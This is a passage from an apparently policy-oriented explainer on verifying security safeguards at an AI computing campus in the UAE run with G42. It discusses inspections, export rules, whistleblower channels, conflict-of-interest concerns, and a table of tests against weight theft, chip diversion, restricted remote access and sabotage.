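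An inspector in another country also depends on the host for visas, permission to enter and perhaps an escort. The strictest limits would probably apply to the halls that hold military data, which may end up inside mountains. The Emirati army would be very unlikely to let a foreign official walk through such a hall without notice, and the Pentagon would not allow it either. The two governments could agree in advance that inspectors will choose trays by serial number and soldiers will bring them out to an agreed room for inspectors to examine.

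American ownership of G42 would extend the US government's legal reach, because US investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. But G42 sells computing to governments partly on the promise that they will keep control over it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

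Employees can see things that visiting inspectors miss. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim, and a tip exposed Linwei Ding. On a campus where most workers hold residence permits from the host country, few will call a reporting line that goes to their employer or the local police. The developer or the exporting government should run the line from abroad and be ready to help callers who have to leave the country.

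### Are American operators and audits enough?

Officials in the Trump administration argued from the start that they had dealt with the risk. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, David Sacks said that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that the government would authorise data centres abroad only if they worked with operators it had approved; his examples included Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and seven colleagues wrote to ask for guardrails to stop chips being passed on to Russia and China.

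American operators could lose business, and American courts can reach their managers. But under the government's rules, American ownership is not enough. The November rule has no exemption for data centres run by American companies. Chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries now need licences, and American recipients there are exempt only if their suppliers report each month which chips they shipped, how many and to whom. The July rule for the UAE has no equivalent, although an unpublished agreement might.

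The July rule also weakened Lutnick's argument, because it lets G42 and Emirati ministries receive chips directly and does not require an American company to run the machines. For the halls that house these chips, his argument now depends only on audits.

Critics also question whether Washington is a neutral judge. Days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, investors including Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. No published evidence shows that the deal changed a security decision, but it makes unpublished conditions harder to accept on trust, because the official who decides whether G42 has met them works for the president.

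The critics are right that the public, Congress and a developer deciding where to put its weights cannot tell from the published documents whether the promised audits have taken place or what they found. They are wrong if they mean that nobody can verify the safeguards, because inspectors could already count serial numbers and the two governments may already be receiving detailed reports. Al Otaiba compared the campus to the UAE's civilian nuclear programme, which has strict safeguards. Rehman, writing about chips, notes that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. To make the comparison hold, the governments could publicly commit to such visits in Abu Dhabi and publish how many they make, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

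An owner or government that can afford only a few tests should choose them by the loss it fears most:

| Loss | Test most likely to reveal it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Repeated, unannounced attempts to take out dummy weights by network and by drive | A route that the testers did not try |
| Chip diversion | Surprise checks of serial numbers in halls and storerooms against the manufacturer's records | Trays that leave after the visit |
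| Remote access by a restricted customer | Ownership checks combined with an independent audit of chip-hours | A front company with a believable business |
| Sabotage | Attacks on the power and cooling controls, planned shutdowns and comparison of the weights' hashes | Malicious code that nobody has triggered yet |
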